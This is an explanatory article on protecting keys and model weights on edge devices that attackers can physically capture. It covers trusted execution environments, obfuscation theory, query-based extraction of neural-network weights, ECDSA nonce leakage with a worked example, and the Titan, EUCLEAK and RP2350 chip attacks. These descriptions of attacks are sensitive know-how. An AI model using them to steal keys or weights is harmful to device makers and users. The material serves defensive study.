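# Protecting secrets and model weights on physically exposed edge devices

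## What an exposed device holds and how its secrets are stored

An edge device is a computer that runs where its user or task is, instead of in a guarded data centre. Examples include phones, doorbell cameras, delivery robots, cars and drones. Many now run artificial intelligence models locally, which cuts delay, works without a network connection and keeps pictures and speech off other people's servers. Such a device holds cryptographic keys, the secret numbers it uses to prove its identity and decrypt its files. It also holds the weights of its models, the millions or billions of numbers that training produced. Makers of bank cards and pay-television boxes faced the problem of protecting keys in strangers' hands decades ago. Model weights are a more recent addition and take up far more storage than keys.

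A device is physically exposed when an attacker can take it away and work on it for as long as they like, with any instruments they can afford. *Tessera* (Naskar, 2026), which proposes a chip design for protecting weights, lists what such an attacker can do beyond an ordinary software break-in. They can read the memory chips just after cutting the power (a cold-boot attack), record traffic between memory and processor with a bus interposer, attach hardware that reads memory directly, or feed the processor old or rearranged ciphertext.

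### Thief, captor and owner

The thief has a device that is switched off. Working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes, so he is left with the storage chips and whatever the manufacturer fixed permanently in the silicon, and he has time to work on them. Encryption works well against him. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, the file system keys on Apple devices depend on a secret inside the processor, so the files can't be read if the storage drive is moved to another device.

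When a captor takes a running device, such as a phone snatched from a hand or a drone forced down with its battery connected, its software has already fetched keys and decrypted files. The captor can keep the device powered and take measurements while it computes.

An owner who attacks his own device is after the maker's secrets, and he can buy more devices to practise on. In *TZ-LLM*, a system for running protected language models on phones, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) consider a curious user who jailbreaks his own phone (removes the operating system's restrictions) to copy a proprietary model. Because the owner knows the passcode, the encryption that protects him from thieves does not protect the maker's secrets from him.

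Published protections for models often do not fully cover physical attacks. Wang and colleagues leave physical attacks on memory out of their threat model. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) excludes side channels, fault injection and anything that requires opening the hardware. Naskar treats the memory chips and the bus as untrusted but trusts everything on the processor die. Research on attacks also rarely involves opening the device. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 papers on attacks against on-device models and classed two as physical, and both of those rely on timing measurements. A claim that a model is "protected" therefore usually means protected against an adversary who controls the operating system but cannot tamper with the hardware.

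### What there is to take

Most connected devices hold an identity key, a private key they use to sign messages that prove which unit they are. Anyone who extracts the key can impersonate that one unit from any computer. If the same key also signs attestations (signed statements of what the hardware is and what it runs), they can forge those too. The maker can stop this by revoking the key, but only if it notices the theft.

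A fleet-wide secret is more valuable to an attacker than a device-specific one, because an attacker who extracts it once can use it against every device of that kind. Apple's processors hold both a unique ID, which no two devices share, and a group ID, which is common to all devices with the same processor model. A fleet-wide secret can also arise through neglect. NVIDIA's *EKB*, the key-storage guide for the company's Jetson computing modules, explains that a board uses a hard-coded test key if nobody has burned its key fuse. A manufacturer that ships products in that state gives them all the same secret, and the source package includes a script that builds files with that key.

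User data consists of messages, photographs and face templates. A drone or patrol robot instead holds mission data, such as routes, imagery and radio settings. The value of this data depends on the victim, and some of it loses value within days.

Model weights lose their value more slowly, and nobody can revoke them. Wang and colleagues say that a proprietary model may cost millions of dollars to develop, and that its owner also loses a lead over competitors if it is stolen. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that an attacker with physical or privileged access can copy a complete model from storage, and that stolen weights help with further attacks, such as crafting inputs that the model misclassifies. A maker can encrypt the weights under a different key on every device, but the decrypted weights are the same on all of them, so an attacker who breaks into the least protected device gets the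 weights used by all the others.

The settings of on-device safety components, such as the thresholds of a content filter, the boundary of a no-fly zone or the speed limit of a robot, differ from other secrets because an adversary gains more by changing them than by reading them. An adversary who reads them can look for inputs that just pass. Secrecy does not prevent changes, so the files need signatures that the device checks. For this reason, Tsiatsikas and colleagues treat tampering with models as an attack on integrity, separate from theft.

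### Hardware for keeping keys

Protection starts from a root key, a secret fixed in the chip from which its other keys are derived. Many chips store it in fuses, microscopic links that can't be restored once burned. Fuses are also the basis of secure boot, in which each piece of start-up software checks the signature on the next before running it. The key that checks these signatures is public and only needs protection against change, while a root key must also stay secret. On NVIDIA's Jetson Orin modules, firmware copies the root key early in start-up from the fuses into a keyslot, a protected store inside a cryptographic engine. Later software can use the key through the engine but can't read it back.

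Who else has seen the root key depends on how the key got into the chip. On Jetson modules, the product's maker generates the key and burns it into the chip, so a copy exists outside the chip at least temporarily. Apple's processors since the A9 generate their root key, called the unique ID, inside the chip during manufacture, and Apple says that neither it nor its suppliers can obtain the value.

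Fuses keep their state without power, so the root key is physically present even in a dead device. A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids this. Transistors of the same design differ slightly from chip to chip, and a PUF circuit measures these differences, corrects for noise and derives the same key each time, so the key isn't stored between uses. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) notes that conventional PUFs require changes during manufacturing, so they can't be added to existing chips. It examines "software PUFs", which usually run ordinary hardware under stress and use the pattern of its errors as the fingerprint. With either kind, the key exists in the clear once the chip has derived it, so a PUF protects better against the thief than against the captor.

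A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a guarded part of the main processor. In Arm's TrustZone, the version common on phones, the processor switches between a normal world, which runs the ordinary operating system and apps, and a secure world, which runs its own small system. A hardware controller blocks the normal world from the secure world's memory. According to the Android Open Source Project, Android's ordinary system stores each key as an encrypted blob that it cannot read or use, and only a trusted program in the secure world handles the raw key. The two worlds share one processor and usually one set of memory chips, and Wang and colleagues note that TrustZone does not encrypt that memory.

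A secure element is a small separate processor built to resist physical attack. Android's version is called StrongBox, and Android Developers' *Android Keystore system* requires it to have its own processor, storage, random-number generator and timer, and measures against package tampering. Apple's Secure Enclave is on the main chip but has its own processor, with circuits that stop its clocks if voltage or frequency leaves the safe range. On recent models it works with a separate storage chip that counts passcode attempts and, after ten failures on an iPhone, erases the secret needed to unlock the data. Such hardware has ample room for keys but very little for anything else. A strong encryption key takes 32 bytes, while an 8-billion-parameter model in Wang and colleagues' tests takes 7.9 GB.

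The trusted platform module (TPM) is a separate chip that holds a computer's keys. It also keeps registers containing hashes (short fingerprints) of the start-up software, and can allow a key to be used only if those hashes match expected values. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) proposes adding the model's own hash, so that inference runs only if the hardware and model are both in the expected state. Keys that the TPM itself uses stay out of system memory, but a key that it releases to the main processor, as in common disk-encryption set-ups, ends up there. The paper says the TPM keeps secrets out of system memory altogether, which is not true of these released keys.

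### Two meanings of "non-extractable"

Makers describe keys in such hardware as non-extractable or non-exportable. In the narrow sense, this means no command returns the key. Android Developers uses the word this way, saying that an attacker who has taken over the operating system might be able to use any app's keys on the device but cannot copy them off it. The broader claim, that nobody can recover the key by measuring, disturbing or dissecting the chip, needs separate evidence. Apple says it designed its encryption engines to resist leaks through timing and power consumption, but this is a statement of design intent, and the lack of an export command doesn't show that the design succeeded.

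An attacker who captures a device may not need to extract its keys, because he may be able to use them in place. With a signing key, he can impersonate the device for as long as he holds it. With a decryption key, he can have the hardware decrypt the files and keep the results after he no longer has the device. Android apps can restrict a key to certain operations or require a recent fingerprint or passcode, and secure hardware normally enforces these conditions. Expiry dates are weaker because the hardware usually has no trustworthy clock of its own. A street camera can't use the strongest of these conditions, the fingerprint or passcode requirement, because it has no user to provide one.

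### One chain of keys, from fuse to weights

One example is a hypothetical camera built on a Jetson Orin module. Its root key is in the fuses. Its maker has put a device key in NVIDIA's encrypted key blob, a file in flash storage that only the secure world can open. The device key encrypts a model key, which encrypts the weights. The upper part of this chain follows NVIDIA's guide. The lower part follows Wang and colleagues, who built theirs on a different processor. The example assumes that the camera's memory is unencrypted, as in their system.

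| Moment | What happens | What exists in the clear, and where |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | The maker generates the root key and burns it into the fuses | Root key, on the maker's computer |
| Power off | Nothing runs | Root key, as the physical state of the fuses; flash holds only ciphertext |
| Early start-up | Firmware loads the root key into a keyslot | Root key, inside the cryptographic engine until software wipes the slot |
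| Secure world starts | The engine derives two keys from the root key; one authenticates the blob and the other decrypts it | Derived keys and device key, in secure-world memory |
| Model loads | The device key unwraps the model key, which decrypts the weight file | Model key and weights, in secure-world memory |
| Model runs | Processor and accelerator fetch weights as they need them | Weights, in the memory chips, on the bus and inside the processor |

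Some of these exposures last longer than necessary. NVIDIA strongly recommends wiping the keyslot after use but leaves this to the software developer. The secure-world program that opens the blob keeps the extracted keys in memory for later requests. Wang and colleagues leave part of the decrypted model in secure memory between queries because reloading it would delay the next answer.

Secrets can also leave the secure world by design. NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption* describes how the secure world on Jetson modules derives a passphrase unique to each device. In NVIDIA's guide for an older release, a program in the normal world then collects this passphrase and passes it to the ordinary disk software. Anyone who controls the operating system at that moment can obtain the passphrase, even though its derivation is well guarded.

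### At rest and in use

Data at rest are in storage with no program working on them, while data in use are in memory or the processor as a program works on them. Apple's *Data Protection classes* shows that protection depends largely on whether the key requires something that isn't on the device. In the strictest class, the key depends on both the processor's unique ID and the user's passcode. If a phone is set to lock immediately, it discards the decrypted key ten seconds after locking. The default class for third-party apps keeps the decrypted key in memory after the first unlock, even when the screen locks again. In the weakest class, only the unique ID protects the key, so the device holds everything needed for decryption. Apple says that in this class "the encryption only affords the benefit of fast remote wipe", which makes all the files unreadable at once by erasing one key.

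A camera or robot that must restart after a power cut, with nobody present and no network, is in the same position as that weakest class. Vandenberghe and colleagues designed for this case. They rejected an earlier scheme in which a remote party releases the keys after attestation, because some devices start without a connection. A thief who finds such a device can become a captor by connecting a battery. Requiring a passcode or a key from a server would stop him, but the device could then no longer start on its own.

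Encrypting the stored model file does not protect the weights once the model is running. Naskar loaded three small networks on a Jetson AGX Xavier and, with administrator rights and no software exploit, read every weight from shared memory byte for byte. Those networks ran in TrustZone's normal world. For a model in the secure world, TrustZone's memory controller should block this route, but it would not stop someone from reading the memory chips directly.

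Encrypting memory gives further protection, although some processors encrypt deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Apple encrypts the Secure Enclave's memory with a new key generated at each startup, and similarly protects the neural network hardware that processes face scans. Naskar's design, which nobody has yet built in silicon, would keep all weights encrypted in memory and decrypt them only on their way into the accelerator. The accelerator would still have to multiply unencrypted numbers, and a chip's power consumption varies with the numbers it multiplies.

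## What theory says about keeping a secret in a device someone else controls

Memory encryption leaves one gap, because an accelerator can only multiply unencrypted numbers. Cryptographers have asked whether software could close it through obfuscation, which means mixing a secret into a program so thoroughly that someone who has the code and watches every step still can't extract it. If that worked for every program, a camera could keep its keys and model secret on ordinary chips.

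### The black-box result

In work first published in 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, gave this aim an exact form. An obfuscator O turns a program P into a program O(P) that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger and slower. The code of O(P) must also tell its holder nothing that he couldn't learn by submitting inputs to P and looking at the answers. For every efficient adversary A who reads the code, there must be an efficient simulator S who can only query P, such that

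|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]| ≤ α(|P|)

Here |P| is the length of the program, and α shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. A and S each output a single bit, so the condition covers only yes-or-no facts about P. Barak and colleagues deliberately chose this weak requirement and proved that no obfuscator can meet it for all programs.

Their proof uses two small programs built from two random strings of k bits, α and β (this α is unrelated to the bound above). Program C returns β if its input is α, and zeros for any other input. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β. Someone who has the code of both, however scrambled, can feed C to D and get 1, which shows that C doesn't always return zeros. Someone who can only query them would have to guess α to learn this, with a chance of about one in 2^k per attempt. Barak and colleagues then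 combined C and D into a single program with a switch that selects between them.

The result holds even if the obfuscator may run for unlimited time, has to hide only one bit, or may produce programs that sometimes give wrong answers. Barak and colleagues also constructed encryption and signature schemes that are secure by the usual definitions, yet anyone can compute the key from any program that encrypts or signs with it. Under common assumptions, the result also covers shallow circuits of threshold gates, which add up their inputs and compare the sum with a cutoff. An artificial neuron works in much the same way, so a neural network's simple structure does not exempt it from the result.

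These counterexamples are contrived, however, and the theorem rules out only a universal method. Some functions can be hidden. For example, a program that accepts one password and rejects everything else can store a hash of the password, and under suitable assumptions a reader learns no more from its code than from trying passwords. Barak and colleagues also proposed weaker definitions that their proof does not rule out. One of them, indistinguishability obfuscation, requires only that nobody can tell apart the obfuscated forms of two equally long programs that compute the same function. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2020 how to build it from well-studied assumptions, but the known constructions are far too slow to run a neural network. The definition also does not guarantee that any particular key or weight stays secret, because if every program for a function reveals its weights, the obfuscated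 one does too.

White-box cryptography is the practical attempt to hide a key in software that an attacker can read. In 2002 Chow, Eisen, Johnson and van Oorschot converted AES, the standard cipher, into a network of lookup tables with a fixed key merged into them. Two years later Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi recovered the key from such tables in about 2^30 steps, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. This break does not follow from the theorem, since AES is not one of the theorem's contrived schemes. The case against relying on a white-box cipher comes from attacks like this one, and a future design might resist them.

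### Running and copying the program

Even if an obfuscator were perfect, a captor could still run the obfuscated program, just as he can use a key without extracting it. He could also copy the program. Barak and colleagues note that anyone who has an obfuscated program O(P) can output O(P) itself, which makes stronger versions of the black-box condition easy to rule out. A phone's owner could copy an obfuscated image classifier to a thousand other machines, where it would work as well as the original, without knowing any of its weights. An attacker could likewise copy a white-box cipher's tables and use them without extracting the key.

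Obfuscation also cannot protect a function that an adversary can learn exactly from queries. According to Barak and colleagues, such functions are trivial to obfuscate. The maker runs the learning algorithm on the program and hands out the result, which reveals nothing that an adversary could not already learn from queries. How much a perfect black box would protect a neural network therefore depends on how much the network's answers reveal.

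### Adding a tamper-proof part

Theorists can prove much more if they assume hardware that the holder can use but can't open. In 2007 Katz modelled such hardware as a token that one party loads with a program of its choice and gives to another party, who can only send it inputs and receive outputs. Katz proved that, with these tokens and a standard cryptographic assumption, parties who distrust each other can jointly compute any function of their private inputs. The protocol stays secure when it runs alongside other protocols, which is impossible in general without some trusted set-up. The model allows for dishonest token makers, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the program inside.

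A token that holds a whole program gives the black-box property by assumption, but its holder can still query it as often as he likes. The one-time programs of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008) can be run only once, and they need much simpler hardware. They use memories that each store two keys. The holder chooses one key, and the memory releases it and destroys the other. The maker encrypts the program as a circuit in which random keys stand for 0 and 1, and supplies memories that hold the two keys for each bit of the input. To run the program, the holder picks an input and uses the matching keys to evaluate the circuit. He can't try a second input because the memories have destroyed the other keys.

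Software alone can't achieve this, since anyone can copy software and run it again. Each run of the construction uses up a fresh encrypted circuit and a fresh set of memories, so a camera that analyses 30 frames per second would need about 2.6 million of each a day. The construction suits a secret that someone uses only a few times, such as a signing right lent for a single contract.

Both proofs depend on the physical assumption. If an attacker can read both keys from the memories, he can run the program again on other inputs, and the proof no longer guarantees that the program's contents stay hidden. The theorems are still useful to a designer because they reduce the problem of protecting a large program to protecting a small, simple part, though they can't show that any real chip meets the assumption.

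### Recovering a network from its answers

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats a neural network as a cipher and its weights as the key. Designers build ciphers, but not neural networks, to withstand an attacker who chooses the inputs. The attack assumes no access to the hardware beyond inputs and outputs, a setting that Carlini and colleagues say includes obfuscated models released to the public.

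The attack works on networks of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. A network with one hidden layer and a single output computes

f(x) = Σ c_j · max(0, a_j·x + b_j) + d

where a_j holds the weights going into neuron j, and c_j is the weight coming out of it. Between the points where neurons switch on or off, the function is a flat plane. When x crosses the point where neuron j switches on, the slope jumps by c_j·a_j. An attacker who measures the slope on both sides of such a crease obtains the weights of that neuron, up to an unknown scale and sign. Once he has a whole layer, he can account for its effect and treat the next layer as the first.

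The largest network that Carlini and colleagues tested had one hidden layer and 100,480 parameters, and was trained to recognise handwritten digits. They recovered it with about 3 million queries in under an hour. Deeper networks were harder because their method searched through every combination of the neurons' unknown signs in a layer, which is 2^256 possibilities for a layer of 256 neurons. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues replaced the search with a statistical test and found all the signs of a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

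That figure covers only the signs of the weights, so it does not show that a full-sized image classifier was extracted. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that the experiment assumed the magnitudes of the weights were known, and that the existing method for finding magnitudes failed in practice beyond the third layer. They fixed that method and ran the full attack on networks with eight hidden layers of only eight neurons each. They recovered more than 99% of the weights that can affect the output, but the few missing weights mattered for about a quarter of the input space. With 16 neurons per layer, the full attack stopped at the seventh layer.

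All these attacks assumed that the attacker knows how many layers the network has and how wide they are. Shen, Chen and colleagues (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, 2026) removed that assumption by guessing the width of each layer in turn, since a wrong guess leaves recognisable traces in the recovered numbers. They recovered the architecture and parameters of every network they tested, though they supplied the correct signs for some of the small ones. Hiding the architecture therefore adds little protection for networks of this kind.

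An attacker who sees only the final label, such as "dog" or "car", gets much less information. A label from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits, or about 3.3 bits for ten classes (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026, *Extraction meets Distillation*). In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) recovered networks of about a thousand parameters from labels alone, but these networks had two to four neurons each, and the computation grows exponentially with the square of the number of neurons.

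| Work | What the attacker sees | Network | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Raw output | 1 hidden layer, 100,480 parameters | 2^21.5 (3 million) | All weights, to within 2^-29.4 |
| Chen, Dong and colleagues | Label only | 1 hidden layer of 2 neurons, 1,029 parameters | 2^19.4 to 2^19.6 (about 700,000) | All weights |
| Liu and colleagues | Raw output | 8 hidden layers of 8 neurons, about 6,800 parameters | 2^27.4 for magnitudes, 2^26.8 for signs (about 300 million together) | All relevant weights for 75% of the input space |
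| Liu and colleagues | Raw output | 8 hidden layers of 8 neurons, about 25,000 parameters | 2^29.4 for magnitudes, 2^27.7 for signs (about 930 million together) | All relevant weights for 73% of the input space |
| Shen and colleagues | Raw output, architecture unknown | 2 hidden layers of 64 neurons, about 55,000 parameters | 2^23.0 to 2^23.7 (8 to 14 million) | Architecture and all weights |

In 2025 Carlini, Chávez-Saab and others presented a label-only attack that they said runs in polynomial time. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute this for deep networks. The attack requires observing each neuron switch on or off, but some neurons in trained networks are almost always on, and the number of queries needed to observe one switching grows exponentially with depth. Ignoring such a neuron corrupts the recovery of later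 layers. Ito and colleagues instead infer the neuron's effect from the next layer, which yields a network that matches the original's outputs as long as those neurons stay on.

Research on extraction attacks is moving quickly. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) applies algebraic methods to networks that return only a label. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) extends the work to convolutional networks, the type common in cameras, without knowledge of their architecture. Defences are newer. Kurian and Aysu proposed the first one aimed at these attacks, which trains the network to resist them, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) already reports breaking it.

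A captor can make such queries more easily than a customer of an online service, because nobody counts them or cuts him off. At 1,000 queries per second, the largest attack by Liu and colleagues would take about eleven days. However, the raw-output attacks assume 64-bit arithmetic and free choice of every input value, whereas edge devices often compute with 8-bit numbers and report only a label or an action. The networks in these attacks are also tiny. The 8-billion-parameter language model that Wang and colleagues ran on their protected system has about 80,000 times as many parameters as the largest network that Carlini and colleagues extracted in 2020. These attacks are not yet a practical way to extract the weights of models that size.

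In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on neural-network hardware, Potluri and Koushanfar judged that query attacks usually get no further than two or three layers. Liu and colleagues have since passed that limit. The survey's other main point still applies, which is that someone who has captured the device can combine queries with side-channel measurements of the values inside the network.

### Weights and functional copies

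Even a perfect query attack can't recover the exact file that the maker stored, because some changes to a network's weights never affect its answers. Canales-Martínez and colleagues list such changes, including reordering the neurons in a layer, and multiplying the weights going into a neuron by a positive constant while dividing the outgoing weights by the same constant. "Weight extraction" from answers therefore means recovering weights that differ from the originals only by such changes. The recovered weights are as useful as the original file.

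A functional copy need only approximate the original's behavior. To make one, an attacker collects answers from the original and trains a new model to imitate them, a method known as distillation. The new model can have a different architecture, and it may behave differently on inputs unlike those the attacker tried. Distillation doesn't depend on ReLU creases or precise outputs, so it scales to models that the exact attacks can't recover. It requires suitable inputs and the computing power to train a model.

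An attacker's copy can closely match the original model's predictions without having the same weights. Biswas and colleagues rebuilt small networks whose predictions matched the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of 5,000 test inputs. Without access to the original weights during the search for signs, their method found the signs less accurately, yet agreement in predictions remained high. On two image classifiers, agreement was only 56% and 58%, even though some stages of the method had privileged access to the original's internals. Because of that access, the results are weak evidence about what an outsider could extract.

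Whether an attacker needs the weights or only a functional copy depends on what they want to do. A competitor who wants a product with similar behaviour may need only a functional copy. Carlini and colleagues mention attackers who use a model's internals to find inputs that evade a spam or abuse filter, and a functional copy may be enough for that too. Someone who wants to continue training the original model, with everything it learned, needs the weights.

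### Devices with nothing secret inside

Another approach is to use the device only for tasks that stay secure even if the attacker learns everything inside it. Rührmair (2019) argues in *Towards Secret-Free Security* that physical unclonable functions (PUFs) generally don't achieve this. They store no key while the power is off, but the manufacturing variations that determine most PUFs' responses must themselves stay secret. An adversary who learns those variations breaks the security just as if he had read a stored key.

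Rührmair's alternative is the SIMPL system, short for "simulation possible but laborious". *SIMPL Systems as a Keyless Cryptographic and Security Primitive* describes it as an irregular physical object that responds to many possible inputs in a complicated way. Its maker publishes a numerical description from which anyone can calculate the response to any input, but only slowly. Whoever holds the object can measure the response quickly.

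To check a device's identity, a verifier sends an unpredictable input, times the reply, and uses the device's public description to check that the response is correct. An impostor who knows every detail of the device can calculate the same response, but too slowly to pass. The device holds no secret to extract, so security depends on this difference in speed and on the difficulty of making a second device that behaves identically.

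The timing requirement is also the main practical difficulty. If the object answers in a microsecond and a fast computer needs a millisecond, a verifier across the internet can't tell them apart, because network delays vary by more than a millisecond. The check is easier for a nearby verifier, such as a reader at a door, than for a server checking a distant camera. The object must also stay measurably faster than new computers throughout the device's life.

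A SIMPL system also proves only that the object is present. Someone who captures the device can pass the test, even after replacing the software around the object. The object's responses can't serve as lasting decryption keys either, because anyone can calculate them given enough time.

### Tasks that need a secret

Anyone who knows every bit stored in a digital device can write software that gives the same answers. If only the genuine device should be able to perform a task, the task must therefore depend on a secret or on a physical property like that of a SIMPL system.

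Checking a signature needs neither, because a captor who reads the public key still can't produce signatures. The same holds for encrypting data to a remote owner's public key, as a camera might do with its recordings. A captor who swapped in his own key could read later recordings, so the owner's key needs the same protection against change as the secure-boot key.

Decrypting stored data without outside help needs a secret. If the device can decrypt its data using only what it contains, so can its software twin. Proving identity with a stored key needs a secret for the same reason. A SIMPL system could replace the key for identification at close range, but not for decryption.

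Computing a function that others must not learn is the hardest of these tasks, and running a proprietary model on a phone is an example. The model's maker has to keep the weights secret and also limit what the answers reveal. Tamper-proof hardware could protect the weights, but someone who captures the phone and can query the model without limit can still train a copy on its answers.

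## Attacks on chips built to hold keys, and what their certificates promised

The proofs about tokens and one-time programs assume a part that its holder can use but can't open. The closest product on sale is the secure element, the small separate chip in bank cards, passports and login keys. Roche (2024) explains in *EUCLEAK* that manufacturers keep a secure element's hardware, software and communication protocols as simple as they can, which leaves an attacker little to work on and makes the chip easier to audit. Independent laboratories attack the chip before it goes on sale. Researchers have still extracted keys from such chips.

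### Measuring, disturbing and opening a chip

In a side-channel attack, the attacker measures a chip while it uses its key. Transistors draw current when they switch, and which ones switch depends on the numbers in the calculation. The power consumption, the magnetic field above the chip and sometimes the running time therefore vary with the key. The attacker records many calculations and looks for the key that best explains the recordings. The equipment is a small magnetic probe, an oscilloscope and a computer, which together cost about €10,000 for the attacks on login keys described below. Preparation can take years, but the measurements on each device take minutes or hours. The chip keeps working, although the attacker may have to cut open the plastic around it.

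Fault injection briefly disturbs the chip with a dip in its supply voltage, a magnetic pulse or a flash of laser light. The processor may then skip an instruction or misread a value, and if that instruction was a security check, the attacker gets past it. Equipment for voltage faults costs a few hundred euros, according to *Inter-CESTI* (2020), a report by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and ten testing laboratories. Attackers spend most of their time finding the right moment to trigger the fault. The device usually survives, though a laser attack requires removing part of the chip's package.

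An attacker can also open the chip and put needles on its wires, or image its memory cells with an ion or electron microscope. These microscopes cost far more than an oscilloscope, but laboratories rent them out. The work takes days or weeks and often destroys the chip. Unlike the other methods, imaging can work on a chip that no longer runs, because the fuses that hold a root key keep their state without power.

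Whether the device survives matters most to an attacker who has only borrowed it. A spy who copies someone's login key has to return it in good condition, or the owner will cancel it. Someone who has captured a drone doesn't have to return it, so if it holds a secret shared by the whole fleet, he can destroy the drone to extract it.

### Why a signing key depends on a one-time number

The best-documented attacks on secure elements target ECDSA, a common method of signing messages. The private key is a number d. The signer also uses a fixed public number N, which is 256 bits long in the version used by login keys. To sign a message whose hash is h, the chip picks a fresh random number k, called the nonce. It multiplies a public point on an elliptic curve by k and derives a number r from the result. It then calculates

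s = (h + rd) / k mod N

"Mod N" means that only the remainder after division by N counts. Dividing by k means multiplying by its inverse, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k mod N. The signature consists of r and s, which anyone may see. Working out k from r alone is infeasible on a curve of this size. However, someone who learns k in another way can rearrange the equation:

d = (sk − h) / r mod N

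Everything on the right is now known, so one leaked nonce reveals the private key. For example, let N = 23, d = 7, h = 5 and k = 3, and suppose r = 4. Then h + rd = 33. The inverse of 3 is 8, because 3 × 8 = 24, which is 1 modulo 23. So s is 33 × 8 = 264, which is 11 modulo 23. An attacker who knows k calculates 11 × 3 − 5 = 28 and divides by 4 to get 7, the private key.

An attacker with enough signatures can recover the private key d from only a few bits of each nonce k. Each signature gives an equation that links a new k to the same d, and a lattice technique can use the known bits to find the one value of d that fits all the equations. A chip therefore has to hide every bit of the nonce each time it signs.

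### The Titan key

Google sells the Titan Security Key, a small USB device that proves its owner's identity at login. It advertised the key's secure element as "designed to resist physical attacks aimed at extracting firmware and secret key material". Lomne and Roche, of the small French security company NinjaLab, extracted a private key from the secure element (*A Side Journey to Titan*, 2021).

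The Titan creates its own keys and never reveals them, so Lomne and Roche could not check their guesses on it. They practised on a programmable smartcard with a similar chip, also from NXP, and loaded it with keys they knew. While the chip multiplied the curve point, the magnetic field above it revealed part of the nonce. A machine-learning program sorted the recordings, and the lattice technique recovered the key from 4,000 signatures on the card and 6,000 on the Titan.

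The attack required opening the chip's package to get a good signal. Roche, Lomne and colleagues report in slides on the attack that the Titan still worked afterwards. To use the attack against a real account, an attacker would first need the account's password, then have to take the device for several hours, return it unnoticed and log in with the copied key.

### EUCLEAK

Three years later Roche found a more serious flaw in chips from Infineon, one of the largest makers of secure elements. His main target was Yubico's YubiKey 5 series, a widely used family of login keys. The flaw was in the step of Infineon's software library that calculates the inverse of k.

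The library used the extended Euclidean algorithm, which divides N by the nonce k, then divides k by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is zero. With N = 23, a nonce of 3 takes three divisions and a nonce of 5 takes four. The time each division takes also depends on its result. Someone who learned the result of every division could work backwards to the nonce. On Infineon's chips, these timing differences were visible in the magnetic field.

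As a defence, Infineon's chip multiplied the nonce by a random mask before inverting it, so the timing revealed only the masked value. But the mask was only 32 bits long, which allows about four billion possibilities. Once Roche had the masked nonce, a standard search method found the real one within seconds.

Roche worked over two years to find the weakness, again using a programmable smartcard as a practice target. Checking a signature also requires an inversion, but of a public number, and Infineon had left that inversion unmasked, so Roche could match the timing patterns to numbers he knew. He then recorded 200 signatures on a YubiKey 5Ci, which took about five minutes. Six recordings suited his method, and five of those each revealed the private key.

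| | Titan key | YubiKey 5Ci |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the chip | NXP | Infineon |
| What leaked | Part of each nonce | Timing of the nonce's inversion |
| Signatures recorded | 6,000 | 200, five of which each revealed the key |
| Time for measurements | About 10 hours | About 5 minutes |
| Later analysis | About 6 hours | About 24 hours, mostly by hand |
| Chip package | Opened | Left intact |
| Equipment | About €10,000 | About €40,000 as used; Roche expects €10,000 to be enough |

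The measurements alone take five minutes. Roche estimates that an attacker would need the device for less than an hour, including opening and reclosing it. He cut open the cases of two other YubiKeys within minutes, but did not study how to close one without leaving traces. An attacker who captures a camera or robot could skip reclosing it.

Roche concluded that every Infineon security chip running the company's library was vulnerable, but he extracted keys only from the smartcard and the YubiKey. On a newer chip, the Optiga Trust M, he saw the same timing differences but did not carry out the full attack. On an Infineon TPM he saw only a similar pattern. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied his conclusion about the newer chips, but it lengthened the mask in its library. Infineon's chips are also in passports, cars and cryptocurrency wallets, but NinjaLab says it had not tested the attack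 on any of these.

In late 2024 a client asked the security consultancy NCC Group to reproduce the attack. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes the attempt. Kondziela had two weeks, too little time to get a commercial probe, so he made one from a half-millimetre loop of wire. He captured the signal of the inversion but ran out of time before he could record it clearly enough to recover a key. NCC Group's web page for the paper nevertheless says that he successfully replicated the attack. His work shows that someone who knows where to look can find the signal with improvised equipment, but it does not independently confirm the key extraction.

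### A public contest to break a chip

Most edge devices rely on the security features of a general-purpose chip, not on a separate secure element. Raspberry Pi launched one such chip, the RP2350, in August 2024. It has secure boot, detectors for voltage faults and a one-time-programmable memory for keys. The memory uses antifuses, which form a connection when programmed instead of breaking one. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to read a secret from that memory. Nobody claimed the prize in the first month, so the company doubled it and extended the contest to the end of the year. It then received four valid entries and paid the full prize for each.

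Aedan Cullen interrupted the power to the antifuse memory during start-up. The memory then kept returning the last value it had read, and the chip used this value as its security settings, which turned on its debugging functions. Marius Muench used a voltage fault to make the start-up software skip one instruction and run unsigned code. He said the project took several months and involved many dead ends. Kévin Courdesses built his own laser system and used it to disrupt the signature check without triggering the fault detectors. Muench's and Courdesses's attacks both let an attacker run their own software, which can then read out the secret.

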